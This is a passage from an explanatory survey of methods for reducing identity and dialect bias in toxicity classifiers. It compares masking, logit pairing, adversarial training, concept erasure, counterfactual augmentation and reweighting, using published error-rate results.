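| CLP, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| CLP, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 4.1 | 11.2 |

Blindness scores zero by construction, since it makes the two versions of a comment identical. The FPR gap is more interesting, and it fell by more than half. But the FNR gap grew by about three points, meaning the share of abuse the classifier missed differed more between groups. Overall AUC was between 0.962 and 0.964 for every model, so a developer who checked only AUC would have noticed neither change.

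Harmless sentences can also receive equal scores that are too high. After blindness, "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" both scored 0.61. At a threshold of 0.8, the classifier no longer flags the first sentence, which is an improvement. At 0.5, it flags both, including the second, which it used to pass. The placeholder had picked up the negative associations of the words it replaced, and scored 0.54 on its own. With the heaviest CLP penalty, both sentences scored 0.14.

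Masking also depends on which terms are on the list. "Christian" was one of the held-out terms, so it was not masked. With masking, "Some people are Christian" scored 0.16 and the same sentence with "Muslim" scored 0.61, compared with 0.04 and 0.46 under ordinary training. The difference between the two religions rose slightly, from 0.42 to 0.45.

Masking a longer list of words can remove too much. In *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024) built a list automatically from Civil Comments by collecting the words most strongly associated with each identity label. The list had 751 words, including "mosque" and "quran" but also "world" and "europe". Masking them all cut the classifier's F1 score from 0.64 to 0.55. F1 combines the share of flagged comments that are toxic with the share of toxic comments that are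 flagged. The method they adapted has people review the list first, but they skipped that step, so a reviewed list would probably lower the score less.

### When swapping the group changes the meaning

Augmentation and CLP both train the classifier to give a comment the same score whichever group it names, but the right score often depends on the group. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult, while "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues call such pairs *asymmetric counterfactuals*. Stereotypes also produce them. If "Norwegian" replaces "immigrant" in the remark about needing new locks, most of the insinuation disappears. Augmentation would still copy the toxic label onto the new sentence, and a blind classifier can't distinguish the two sentences.

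Garg and colleagues reasoned that asymmetric pairs should be rarer among benign comments. Swapping the group named in a benign comment usually leaves it benign, whereas a toxic comment may be toxic only because of the group it names. They therefore trained a version of CLP that applied the penalty only to benign comments, hoping the model would still distinguish between groups in toxic ones.

The benign-only penalty also made the model less sensitive to identity in toxic comments. Swapping the group in a toxic comment changed its score by 0.241 on average under ordinary training, but by only 0.029 with the penalty. The model uses the same representation of each identity word in every comment, and the penalty made those representations more alike. The average cosine similarity between identity words, which is 1 when two representations point the same way, was 0.25 under ordinary training and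 0.81 with a heavy penalty. At 0.81, the model had little ability to distinguish "gay" from "straight" in any comment.

Among toxic comments with identity terms, the CLP model with λ = 5 missed 83 that the ordinary model had caught, and caught 20 that the ordinary model had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 were asymmetric, meaning that their toxicity depended on the group mentioned, compared with none of the 20. The ordinary model may have caught some of the other 56 because an identity term raised their scores.

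### Training against an adversary

Masking can't do much about an authorship disparity, because no single word identifies the writer as an AAE speaker. Adversarial training instead changes the representation that an *encoder* produces from the text. A classifier predicts the label from this representation, and a second network, the *adversary*, predicts the protected attribute from it. The adversary is trained to improve its predictions, while the encoder is trained to make them worse. If the adversary ends up doing no better than chance, the representation should no longer contain the attribute.

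Elazar and Goldberg showed in 2018 that this inference is unsafe. They trained encoders on 166,000 tweets to predict either whether a tweet was positive or negative or whether it mentioned another user. They balanced the data so that each dialect was equally common under each label. Even so, when the encoders were trained without an adversary, a network trained afterwards on the finished representation (an *attacker*) could identify the dialect 64.5% of the time for the sentiment encoder and 71.5% for the mention encoder.

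With an adversary, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, as intended, but new attackers with the same architecture and data reached 56.0% and 63.1%. On tweets that the sentiment encoder had never processed, an attacker reached 59.7%. An adversary's low accuracy shows only that this particular network can't recover the attribute, and its weights were changing alongside the encoder's. A new attacker can learn to use whatever information remains because the representation is now fixed.

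Stronger adversarial training helped only somewhat. Using five adversaries at once reduced the sentiment attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but a very heavy adversarial weight reduced the sentiment classifier's accuracy to chance. At least nine of ten attackers correctly identified the dialect of some tweets, including "Going over Bae house", whose grammar indicates the dialect as much as its vocabulary does.

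None of this measures a disparity, however, because a representation may contain dialect information that the classifier ignores. Error rates are what matter to the people whose posts are removed, and Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) measured them in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*.

They first trained an encoder and a toxicity classifier in the usual way. Then they alternated between training an adversary to predict dialect and updating the encoder and classifier to minimise

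α × L(toxicity prediction, label) + (1 − α) × L(adversary's output, 0.5),

where L is the prediction loss. The second term is smallest when the adversary can do no better than answer 0.5 for every tweet. They set α to 0.05, which puts 95% of the weight on hiding the dialect. An existing model supplied the dialect labels, and they counted a tweet as AAE if that model gave it a probability of at least 80%.

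They repeated this with two training sets, the one by Founta and colleagues and the Davidson dataset, which contains about 25,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The table gives FPRs for AAE tweets, in per cent, before and after adversarial training. The 20,000-tweet sample comes from a separate collection of AAE, and Xia and colleagues assumed all of it was harmless.

| Training data | AAE tweets tested | Wrongly called offensive or abusive | Wrongly called hateful |
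|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | Founta test set | 20.9 → 17.7 | 3.2 → 2.6 |
| Founta | 20,000-tweet sample | 16.4 → 14.3 | 5.0 → 4.5 |
| Davidson | Davidson test set | 38.3 → 42.6 | 0.7 → 2.1 |
| Davidson | 20,000-tweet sample | 23.7 → 24.3 | 0.3 → 0.8 |

On the Founta data, the method prevented about one in six of the false "abusive" flags on AAE tweets, and accuracy fell by only about a point. That's useful, but the classifier still flagged a lot of harmless AAE tweets (17.7%). Xia and colleagues report no FPRs for other dialects, so it isn't clear how much the disparity shrank. If adversarial training also reduced false positives on standard English, the gap may have barely changed.

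On the Davidson data, every rate rose. Xia and colleagues point out that annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in that test set as toxic, which left only 49 benign ones, so two or three tweets could account for the increase in the third row. That doesn't explain the smaller increases on the 20,000-tweet sample, which more likely come from the training data. If almost every AAE tweet there is labelled toxic, the model has hardly any examples of harmless AAE, and hiding the dialect doesn't add any.

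The training also hid dialect only partially. The adversary's accuracy at predicting dialect fell by roughly 6 to 10 points on one dataset and 2 to 5 on the other. When training continued beyond that, the classifier's accuracy at detecting toxicity dropped sharply.

The experiments from 2018 and 2020 used small recurrent networks, which pretrained language models have since replaced. Schäfer and colleagues applied the adversarial method to one of the newer models, BERT, and to identities mentioned in the text. They trained on 100,000 Civil Comments with adversaries at three levels: whether a comment mentions any group, which kind of group (such as a religion), and which specific group. Toxicity F1 was 0.63 or 0.64 in all the main configurations, compared with 0.64 for ordinary training and 0.55 for masking. Adversarial training therefore seems to harm toxicity detection less than masking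 does, but it may not remove the identity information. Schäfer and colleagues judge removal by the accuracy of the adversaries trained alongside the encoder, a measure that Elazar and Goldberg warned against trusting.

It is less certain whether it made the classifier more even-handed. F1 improved for about two thirds of the less common identities, but it varied more across the 14 identities with at least 100 test comments. Under ordinary training, F1 for these 14 ranged from 0.52 to 0.65. In the model that kept information about whether a group was present but suppressed which one, it ranged from 0.48 for comments about atheists to 0.70 for those about mental illness. Both extremes come from a few hundred comments and a single training run, so the wider range could be due to chance. F1 also combines false positives and false negatives and depends on how common toxic comments are, so these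 figures can't show how the FPR gap changed.

### Erasing the attribute from a finished representation

Retraining an encoder is expensive. *Linear erasure* leaves the model as it is and edits the representation with a fixed formula. The best-known method is LEACE, from Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, and it has three steps. First it rescales the representations so that they vary equally in every direction and no two directions are correlated. Then it finds the directions that correlate with the group (with two groups, there is just one) and removes each representation's component along them. Finally it reverses the rescaling. In symbols,

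r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X]),

where W does the rescaling, W⁺ reverses it, P picks out the group-related directions and E[X] is the average representation.

After this edit, the average representation is the same for every group. Belrose and colleagues prove that the averages are equal if and only if no linear classifier can predict the group better than one that always gives the same answer. They also prove that no other edit of this form changes the representations less, measured by mean squared change. The guarantee against linear prediction is exact for the data used to compute the edit and approximate for new text.

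LEACE's guarantee does not cover nonlinear models. Suppose one feature is always 0 in standard English tweets, and is −1 in half of AAE tweets and 1 in the other half. Both averages are 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove, but a rule that checks whether the feature is 0 identifies the dialect every time. Real representations have this problem too. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) point out in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* that nonlinear models can still recover an attribute after linear erasure.

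Even a linear classifier can keep most of its disparity after the sensitive attribute is erased from its inputs. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, which a classifier used to predict each person's profession. The gap between men and women in the rate of correct predictions, averaged over professions, fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier on the edited representations, as developers would be tempted to do, accuracy rose by 0.8 points and the gap rose to 0.158.

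Error rates can still differ by gender even when no linear classifier can detect gender, because LEACE equalises the average over everyone, while error rates are measured among people with the same correct label. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that equalising over everyone conflicts with equalising among people with the same correct label whenever the label and the group are related.

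A version of the argument for toxicity takes only a few lines. Suppose that 27% of comments about group A are toxic and 7% of those about group B, as in the earlier example. Let a linear score average y for toxic comments and x for benign ones, the same in both groups. Erasure makes the two groups' overall averages equal, so

0.27y + 0.73x = 0.07y + 0.93x, and therefore 0.20(y − x) = 0.

The score must either give toxic and benign comments the same average, which makes it close to useless, or treat the groups differently within each label. For example, if toxic comments are to average one point more than benign ones, every comment about group A must score 0.2 points lower than a comment about group B with the same label. At a single threshold, the classifier would then tend to miss more of the abuse aimed at group A, which receives more abuse than group B.

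Joint balancing removes the conflict by making the two shares equal. He and colleagues also address the conflict, using a variant of LEACE that removes only the differences between groups among examples with the same label. On chest X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE. They tested it only on images, and in toxicity classification it would inherit any bias in the labels.

Nonlinear erasure tries to make the whole distribution of representations match across groups, not just the average. Belrose and colleagues suspect that doing this without destroying useful information is intractable in general. Saillenfest and Lemberger found a trade-off when they tested several methods on a balanced set of tweets, with sentiment as the task. At its strongest setting, their own method cut the gap between dialects in correct predictions from 0.150 to 0.042, but accuracy fell from 75.8%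 to 67.4%. An older method cut the gap to 0.066 and lost only about two points of accuracy.

In *MUtE*, Saillenfest (2026) erased religion from representations of comments in the Jigsaw toxicity dataset until a nonlinear network could predict it no better than by always guessing the most common category. But he reported fairness results only for biographies and tweets. On the tweets, the gap fell from 0.156 to 0.094. He also warns that erasing one attribute may lead a model to rely on proxies for it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) likewise describes erasure as "not a fairness guarantee", because an attribute can be entangled with content that the task needs.

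### Whether a classifier needs to know the target

That entanglement is the main objection to removing the attribute, because a model that can't identify the target would seem unable to recognise hate speech. Critics make the same complaint about platform rules that ignore which group an insult targets.

Schäfer and colleagues trained one model to suppress even the information that a comment mentions a group, and its F1 was 0.63, one point lower than under ordinary training. This small drop does not refute the objection, because overall F1 can hold steady while the model gets worse at the smaller number of comments where the target matters. The model was detecting toxicity, which is broader than hate speech, and 39% of the toxic comments in their data mention no identity. For example, "What a piece of human garbage" is toxic whoever it refers to.

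In a second test, which addresses the objection better, Schäfer and colleagues removed all comments about religion from the training data and tested the models on the full range of comments. The model without information about whether a comment mentioned any group scored 0.58, compared with 0.63 for ordinary training. A model that suppressed only which group a comment mentioned also scored 0.63. These are again single runs, but they suggest that information about whether a comment mentions a group helps a classifier more than information about which group it mentions.

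Defenders of removal can reply that only unwarranted uses of the cue should be removed, so that "immigrant" still counts in the remark about the locks. This seems to be the right aim, but blindness clearly fails to achieve it. The failure of benign-only CLP shows how hard it is to limit the effect to the right comments.

With the mildest CLP penalty (λ = 0.05), the effect of swapping groups fell by half in benign comments, from 0.140 to 0.071. In toxic comments, where the group is more likely to matter, it fell by about a third, from 0.241 to 0.165. This penalty was also the only method Garg and colleagues tried that reduced both error gaps, although the FPR gap was still 5.8 points and the FNR gap 7.8.

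## Experiments that balance the training data

Unlike masking, balancing leaves identity words in the comments and changes the mix of comments that contain them. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw, the company's unit behind Perspective API, checked the labels in its training data and found them accurate, but users still reported that the model flagged harmless comments with identity terms. A second audit showed that most of the training comments with terms for race, religion and gender were toxic and correctly labelled, and that there were too few harmless ones. In theory, balancing should work well here, because the labels are right and the unwanted correlation comes from known words.

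### Adding harmless text

Dixon and colleagues measured the shortage in their Wikipedia comments. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About a tenth of all comments were toxic, so roughly 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic. Other terms were much less skewed. By the same calculation, about 11% of comments containing "black" were toxic, which is close to the overall rate.

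For each of the most skewed terms, they added enough harmless passages to bring the toxic share of texts containing it down to that of the whole dataset. They took the passages from Wikipedia articles and assumed the text was harmless. When people labelled 1,000 of the passages as a check, they found 99.5% harmless. The passages also had to match the comments in length, because toxic comments tend to be short. If all the new text had been long, the model could have learned that "gay" is harmless in long texts and kept flagging it in short ones.

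In total they added 4,620 passages to 127,820 comments, an increase of less than 4%. Based on the published percentages, "gay" alone needed about 3,200, so it probably accounted for around two thirds of the added passages.

They compared this model with one trained on the original comments and with a control that received 4,620 random Wikipedia passages. They trained each version ten times because results vary from run to run, and tested for bias on their template sentences. Each equality difference in the table is the sum of how far each term's result is from the overall result.

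| | Original data | Balancing passages added | Random passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality difference, false positives | 74.13 | 52.94 | 77.72 |
| Equality difference, false negatives | 36.73 | 30.73 | 36.91 |
| Equality difference, pinned AUC | 6.37 | 4.07 | 6.84 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.957 |

Balancing cut the false positive equality difference by 29%, while adding random passages raised it slightly, so the improvement came from the choice of passages rather than the extra text. Balancing also cut the false negative equality difference by 16%, whereas masking identity terms widened the gap in false negatives in the experiment by Garg and colleagues. Balancing had almost no effect on AUC for ordinary comments.

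A single model can't score above 51, because the list has 51 terms and no term's error rate can differ from the overall rate by more than 1. Dixon and colleagues don't explain why their totals are higher, but adding up all ten runs would account for them. If so, the average term's FPR differed from the overall rate by 14.5 percentage points before balancing and 10.4 points afterwards. That's a useful reduction, but the remaining gap is still large.

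The template sentences are also much simpler than real comments. A model that correctly labels "I am a gay person, ask me anything" as non-toxic may still flag a heated but civil argument about gay marriage, and encyclopaedia articles contain few examples of how people argue. However, the added passages looked nothing like the templates, so the model can't have improved just by memorising the test.

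### Swapping identities

Dixon and colleagues had to find new text for each term. Counterfactual augmentation, which Garg and colleagues also tried, creates the missing examples by swapping identity terms in comments the developer already has. If the developer adds a copy of every comment about Muslims that is about Christians instead, with the same label, and vice versa, the same share of comments about each group will be labeled toxic. Both groups will also appear in the same contexts, so swapping balances combinations such as "Muslim" and "country" as well as single words.

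*Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2018) tested an early form of balancing that swapped gendered words in the training data. A literature review, *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019), gives an example in which names are also replaced with placeholders, so "Mary likes her mother Jan" becomes "E1 likes his father E2". According to the review, swapping greatly reduced the differences between male and female error rates.

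Elsafoury and Katsigiannis ran a broader comparison on Civil Comments with three pretrained language models, BERT and its variants ALBERT and RoBERTa. They compared comments about women and men, about Black or Asian people and white people, and about Jews or Muslims and Christians. For each of the nine combinations of model and attribute, they calculated the gaps in FPR, AUC and TPR (the share of toxic comments that the model catches).

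They first equalised the share of toxic comments about each group, which had ranged from 5% to 20%. They copied toxic comments, changing a few words, until about half of the comments about each group were toxic. All three gaps shrank in only two of the nine cases, and overall AUC fell for every model. However, the AUC gap shrank in eight cases, so the models ranked comments more evenly across groups even where their decisions became less even.

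The balancing also made toxic comments far more common, so it was not a clean test of equal shares. As a result, the models flagged more comments of every kind, which changes error rates at a given threshold. Elsafoury and Katsigiannis suspect that this explains the disappointing results.

Identity swapping avoided that problem by keeping the toxic shares at 10% for gender and religion and 20% for race. All three gaps shrank in six of the nine cases, and overall AUC rose slightly for every model. Each cell in the table gives RoBERTa's FPR gap, then its TPR gap, in percentage points.

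| RoBERTa | Gender | Race | Religion | Overall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.5 / 3.2 | 0.3 / 1.1 | 2.2 / 16.0 | 0.851 |
| Equal toxic shares | 0.6 / 0.5 | 1.4 / 1.1 | 1.9 / 7.1 | 0.842 |
| Swapped identities | 0.1 / 0.9 | 1.8 / 3.8 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 0.873 |
| Both | 0.0 / 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.6 | 0.1 / 0.4 | 0.825 |

Swapping nearly eliminated the disparity for religion, reducing the TPR gap from 16 points to 0.3, but it widened both gaps for race. BERT's TPR gap for race also grew, from 0.2 points to 1.9.

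Combining the two methods produced the most even results. None of the three gaps exceeded 0.8 points for any model or attribute, but overall AUC fell by 0.020 to 0.044. Elsafoury and Katsigiannis recommend swapping alone, which is reasonable for a site that can't accept missing more abuse or removing more harmless comments. But the combination is better evidence on whether balancing can bring the gaps close to zero on this test.

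They also tried projection, a form of linear erasure that removes the directions in which representations differ between sentences with different identity words. Applied before the models learned to detect toxicity, projection shrank all three gaps in only one of nine cases. Applied afterwards, it brought many gaps to zero, but AUC fell to between 0.42 and 0.56, about the level of guessing. Most of the models then flagged almost everything or almost nothing, which makes the error rates equal without making the classifier fair in any useful sense.

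One published improvement probably looks too large because of a typing error. Elsafoury and Katsigiannis list BERT's initial FPR gap for gender as 0.008 in one table and 0.09 in the others. Their other starting values differ between tables by no more than about 0.001, so the 0.09 should probably be 0.009. Swapping would then have cut the gap from about 0.9 percentage points to 0.3, rather than from 9.

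### How the test set affects the result

Elsafoury and Katsigiannis used the same kind of swaps to build their test set. They started with about 21,000 real comments that each mentioned one group, then added copies about the other groups, for a total of 55,476 comments. They reasoned that real comments about different groups differ in content and in the share that is toxic, which makes gaps between groups hard to interpret.

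They were right that the test set matters. Before they changed the models, RoBERTa's TPR gap for race was 12.7 points on the real comments but 1.1 on the swapped set. For religion, the gap rose from 3.0 points on the real comments to 16.0 on the swapped set. The most impressive result in the table, the fall from 16.0 to 0.3, therefore starts from a gap that was only 3.0 on real comments. They tested the balanced models only on the swapped set, so we don't know how much these models would improve on real comments.

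Tests with swapped sentences isolate the effect of the group's name, while tests with real comments also include the effect of what people tend to say about each group. Either effect can get a user's harmless posts removed.

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) describes a similar pattern in large language models that classify hate speech. One model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people but at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On matched sentences, its excess error rate for Black people was 3.6 points. Much of the original gap therefore came from the wording of the test statements and would remain even if the classifier ignored the group's name. Gaps in false negatives mostly remained after matching, so better test sets won't eliminate every disparity.

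Elsafoury and Katsigiannis could also have hidden some disparities by averaging the error rates for comments about Black and Asian people before comparing them with the rate for comments about white people. If the FPR were 6% for Black people, 2% for Asian people and 4% for white people, the gap would be zero even though the model flagged harmless comments about Black people three times as often as those about Asian people. This could well happen, since 27% of the original test comments about Black people were toxic, compared with 7% of those about Asian people.

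They also measured how much scores changed when they swapped the identity in a test comment. For RoBERTa, the average change between Black and white identities fell from 0.024 to 0.006 after training on swapped comments. But the formula averages the changes before dropping the sign, so an increase of 0.2 in one comment cancels a decrease of 0.2 in another. A model with a low value doesn't consistently favour one group, but it may still score the two comments in a pair differently.

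They had no information about the annotators and didn't study label bias. Swapping can hide this problem because each copy keeps the original label. Suppose annotators wrongly mark some harmless remarks about Muslims as toxic. The swapped data would contain the same remarks about Christians, also marked toxic. A model trained on this data would wrongly flag both versions, closing the gap by flagging more people's harmless comments.

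Copying labels can also introduce errors even when the original labels are correct, because some insults depend on the group they name. Elsafoury and Katsigiannis considered this unlikely in their data, since the most common words in toxic and benign comments were similar. That's weak evidence, and "terrorists" was among the ten most common words in their toxic comments about Muslims but not in the benign ones.

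### Harmless and hostile sentences

Good results on harmless sentences can also hide worse results on hostile ones. Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, tested the two separately. They began with 2,649 Dutch posts that contained at least one of 85 terms for social groups, then created swapped versions in four ways:

- *Dictionary*: replace each term with others of the same kind and part of speech.
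- *Likelihood*: accept a replacement only if a language model finds the new sentence at least as probable as the original.
- *Listed prompt*: ask a large language model to choose replacements from the 85 terms.
- *Open prompt*: let the large language model choose freely.

The likelihood method is meant to avoid swaps that change the point of a sentence. In "All Moroccans should go back to their country", it would be more likely to accept "Turks" than "Germans" as a replacement for "Moroccans", because Dutch speakers more often direct this remark at minorities.

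Bauer and colleagues trained a Dutch version of BERT on each set and tested it on 34 short templates, such as "hug [term]" and "destroy [term]". The first two columns show how much the model's output changed, on average, when one term replaced another. The third shows the equalised odds difference, usually the largest gap between groups in either TPR or FPR.

| | Change, harmless templates | Change, toxic templates | Equalised odds difference |
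|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Dictionary | 0.003 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Likelihood | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Listed prompt | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Open prompt | 0.011 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

Every method nearly eliminated the effect of swapping groups in harmless templates but increased it in toxic ones. After training on the swapped posts, the model's response to a hostile phrase depended more on which group the phrase targeted. The average of the two effects fell from 0.24 to between 0.10 and 0.16, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the increase in toxic templates.

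Bauer and colleagues suspect that unrealistic swaps added noise. Some sentences were ungrammatical, and others made no sense, such as "coming out as old". In one case, a language model changed the Dutch idiom for discrediting someone, literally "to make someone black", into "to make someone white". But the likelihood method had the best results of the four methods on toxic templates, even though it also produced unnatural sentences. It also created the most training data, with 49,104 posts compared with 15,175 to 21,562 for the others, so its better results may be due to the amount of data.

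### Balancing dialects

Swapping identity terms doesn't help people whose posts get flagged because of how they write. A developer can instead balance the number of posts in each dialect, or the share of each dialect's posts that are labelled toxic, but this requires guessing the dialect of every post.

In *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, Iftimie and Zinn (2020) used an existing model to sort the tweets collected by Founta and colleagues into AAE and "white-aligned" English. They then built two training sets, each with equal numbers of tweets from the two dialects. The share of tweets with each label differed between dialects in the first set, much as in the original data, and was the same in the second.

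Equalising the label shares widened the gap in false "abusive" labels between AAE and white-aligned English from 4.4 percentage points to 5.8. RoBERTa wrongly labelled 8.9% of AAE tweets and 4.5% of white-aligned tweets as abusive with the first training set, and 10.7% and 4.9% with the second. Accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.7%. False "hateful" labels fell from 2.7% to 1.5% for AAE but rose from 0.8% to 2.3% for white-aligned English.

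The way Iftimie and Zinn balanced the data may explain this. They equalised the label shares by dropping only white-aligned tweets, which raised the share of that set labelled toxic. They gave RoBERTa no new examples of harmless AAE and did not correct annotators' labelling errors.

Balancing seemed to help adversarial training. With the first training set, one adversarial method left the rates of false "abusive" labels almost unchanged, at 8.9% and 4.4%. With the second, the rates were 8.6% and 5.9%, a gap of 2.7 points. But the gap narrowed partly because the method wrongly labeled more white-aligned tweets abusive, and accuracy fell to 74.9%. Iftimie and Zinn give one result for each setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

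### A rule against making any group worse off

In *Debiasing by obfuscating with 007-classifiers promotes fairness in multi-community settings*, Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025) argue that a developer shouldn't close a gap by harming other users. They count a method as successful only if it reduces the gap by at least 4%, doesn't raise any false positive rate, and doesn't lower any F1 score by more than 5%.

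They assigned tweets to African American, Hispanic, Asian or white writers based on the dialect a model inferred. The high-error set contained every community whose FPR was at least half the highest community's FPR, and the gap was the difference between the average FPR of that set and the average FPR of the remaining communities. The communities in the high-error set varied with the model and dataset, but African American writers had the highest FPR in all three datasets.

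The method starts with every harmless tweet that the classifier wrongly flags in a validation set. A program finds the word that contributes most to a second classifier's decision and replaces it with a random word, repeating this until the second classifier no longer flags the tweet. For example, "I can't fucking believe it" becomes "I can't pineapple believe it". The developer then adds the altered tweets to the training data as harmless examples and retrains the classifier. Communities with more false positives contribute more new examples, so the method doesn't require information about who wrote each tweet.

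Shrestha and Srinivasan tested the method with five models, three datasets and four choices of second classifier. It satisfied the rule in 48 of the 60 combinations and reduced the gap by an average of 8.2% in those 48. Existing methods satisfied the rule in only one of 23 runs. One existing method, preferential sampling, deletes or duplicates selected tweets to balance the Davidson data between African American English (AAE) and other tweets.

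| Davidson tweets | FPR, high-error communities | FPR, white writers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 20.7% | 9.5% | 11.2 points |
| Preferential sampling | 35.2% | 30.7% | 4.5 points |
| Best version of the new method | 18.5% | 8.6% | 9.9 points |

Preferential sampling cut the gap by 60%, but African American, Hispanic, Asian and white writers all became more likely, on average, to have harmless tweets removed. The new method closed much less of the gap but reduced false positives in both sets. If the aim is to help people whose posts are wrongly removed, the new method (last row) is clearly better, although it still leaves a gap of 9.9 points.

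Some existing methods narrowed the gap but made classification worse. On HatEval, a dataset of tweets about immigrants and women, a method called Differential Tweetment cut the gap by 95% by flagging almost no harmless tweets. But the F1 score for the high-error communities fell by 38%, which suggests that the method also missed much more abuse.

However, the choice of limits affects which methods pass. On the Founta tweets, Differential Tweetment cut the gap by 44% and roughly halved false positives in both sets, but it failed the rule because F1 for the high-error communities fell by 11%. A site that cares most about wrongful removals might accept that loss to get a much larger reduction than the new method achieved.

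Their comparison also can't show whether identity swapping would pass. One of the existing methods they compare is called "counterfactual data augmentation", but it swaps no identities. It adds the wrongly flagged tweets unchanged and labels them toxic, which would probably make false positives worse.

The rule is also less strict than it sounds. Shrestha and Srinivasan check averages for the high-error set, the low-error set and all four communities, so one community could do worse while its set's average improves. They also identify false positives from the annotators' labels, so if annotators marked a harmless AAE tweet as toxic, flagging it counts as correct and the method never adds a harmless version of it. There could be many such labelling errors, since annotators had labelled 72% of the African American tweets in the study's Founta data as toxic, compared with 21% of the white ones.

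### Generating new examples

Large language models can now write training examples for groups that existing datasets cover poorly. *PersonaHate* (2026) describes a system in which eight language models use a pool of 457,000 personas to write hate speech about 34 identity groups. Each text's label combines those of several automated or human judges. Classifiers trained on these texts performed competitively on four outside benchmarks. This suggests that broader coverage helps classifiers handle unfamiliar datasets, but good overall performance doesn't show that error rates are similar across the 34 groups.

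In *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026) converted comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and trained a small classifier on them. The classifier wrongly flagged 10.8% of harmless comments that mentioned Black people, compared with 2.7% of other harmless comments.

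They then identified the training comments that this kind of classifier tended to get wrong and tried two ways of adding more like them. The first, oversampling, added four exact copies of each comment. The second generated eight new examples per comment with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data. All eight kept the original's identity information, but four had the original label and four had the opposite one.

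Copying made the disparity worse. The FPR for comments that mentioned Black people rose to 15.8%, and the gap grew from 8.2 points to 11.9. The classifier also caught more abuse, so the copies seem to have made it more likely to flag comments in general. Generated examples reduced the FPR to 7.4% and the gap to 4.6 points, but the classifier caught 40.3% of the abuse in comments that mentioned Black people instead of 46.5%.

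Adding generated examples did not help where the original gap was small. For comments that mentioned men, it widened the FPR gap from 1.4 points to 1.7, while oversampling widened it to 3.1. These figures come from a single run, so the smaller change may be due to chance. Reweighting the existing comments reduced the gap for mentions of Black people to 0.3 points, much closer to zero than either way of adding data, but the share of abuse the classifier caught in those comments fell to 24.7%.

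## Experiments that reweight groups during training

A developer can also balance a dataset by changing how much each comment counts in training, without adding, deleting or rewriting any comments. If a comment has a weight of 5, the model's error on it counts five times. The developer can set the weights in advance based on the size of each group, or adjust them during training based on how badly the model does on each group. Both methods have raised accuracy for the groups that classifiers handle worst, but large gaps between groups remain.

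### How the weights work

Reweighting by identity and label starts by sorting comments into groups such as "toxic and mentions Muslims" or "benign and mentions Muslims". If there are N comments and G groups, and group g contains n_g comments, each comment in that group gets the weight

w = N / (G × n_g).

Each comment's weight is the size its group would have if all groups were equal, divided by the group's actual size. In the earlier example of 10,000 comments, the 280 toxic comments that mention gay people would each get a weight of 8.9, and the 8,280 benign comments that don't mention them would each get 0.3.

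These weights differ from the ones Schrouff and colleagues used, which kept the overall toxic share at 10%. Here every group has the same total weight, so toxic comments make up half of the weighted data, and a model trained on it is likely to flag more comments of every kind. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, saw this increase when they trained small neural networks on 50,000 comments from each of four groups: toxic or benign, with or without an identity mention. For their best network, the FPR rose from 3% to 11% for comments that mention an identity and from 1% to 6% for the rest. They take the lower ratio between the two rates as a sign of less bias, but the difference grew from 2 percentage points to 5.

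The second method is group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, describe the version most researchers use. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, while Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimise over models θ: max over groups g of L_g(θ),

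where L_g is the average loss in group g. Each group has a share q_g of the total weight. At every step, the algorithm updates the shares,

q_g ← q_g × exp(η L_g),

rescales them so that they add up to 1, and then adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss Σ q_g L_g. The constant η controls how fast the shares change. If η is 0.001 and two groups have losses of 0.7 and 0.2, the first group's share grows by 0.05% per step relative to the second's. After 2,000 steps with the same losses, it would have grown 2.7-fold.

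Fixed weights therefore depend on how rare a group is, while Group DRO's weights depend on how hard the group is to classify. Sagawa and colleagues compared these methods on a task that involves comparing two sentences. Accuracy in the worst group was 66.4% with ordinary training, 64.8% with fixed weights, and 77.7% with Group DRO.

Neither method helps much if the network memorises its training data, because the loss is then close to zero in every group and reweighting it changes little. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs. When the networks fitted every training photograph, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both Group DRO and ordinary training. Stopping training early raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 88.3%.

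### Ranking, errors and calibration

Surana compared ordinary training with both methods on 200,000 comments from the Civil Comments dataset, using 160,000 for training and 20,000 for testing. The model was DistilBERT, a small version of BERT. For reweighting, Surana capped the weights at 50 so that rare groups wouldn't dominate training.

Each cell below lists the results for ordinary training, reweighting and Group DRO, in that order. The error gap is the group's error rate minus the background's, in percentage points, at a threshold of 0.5. Errors include both false positives and false negatives. The calibration gap is the group's expected calibration error (ECE) minus the background's.

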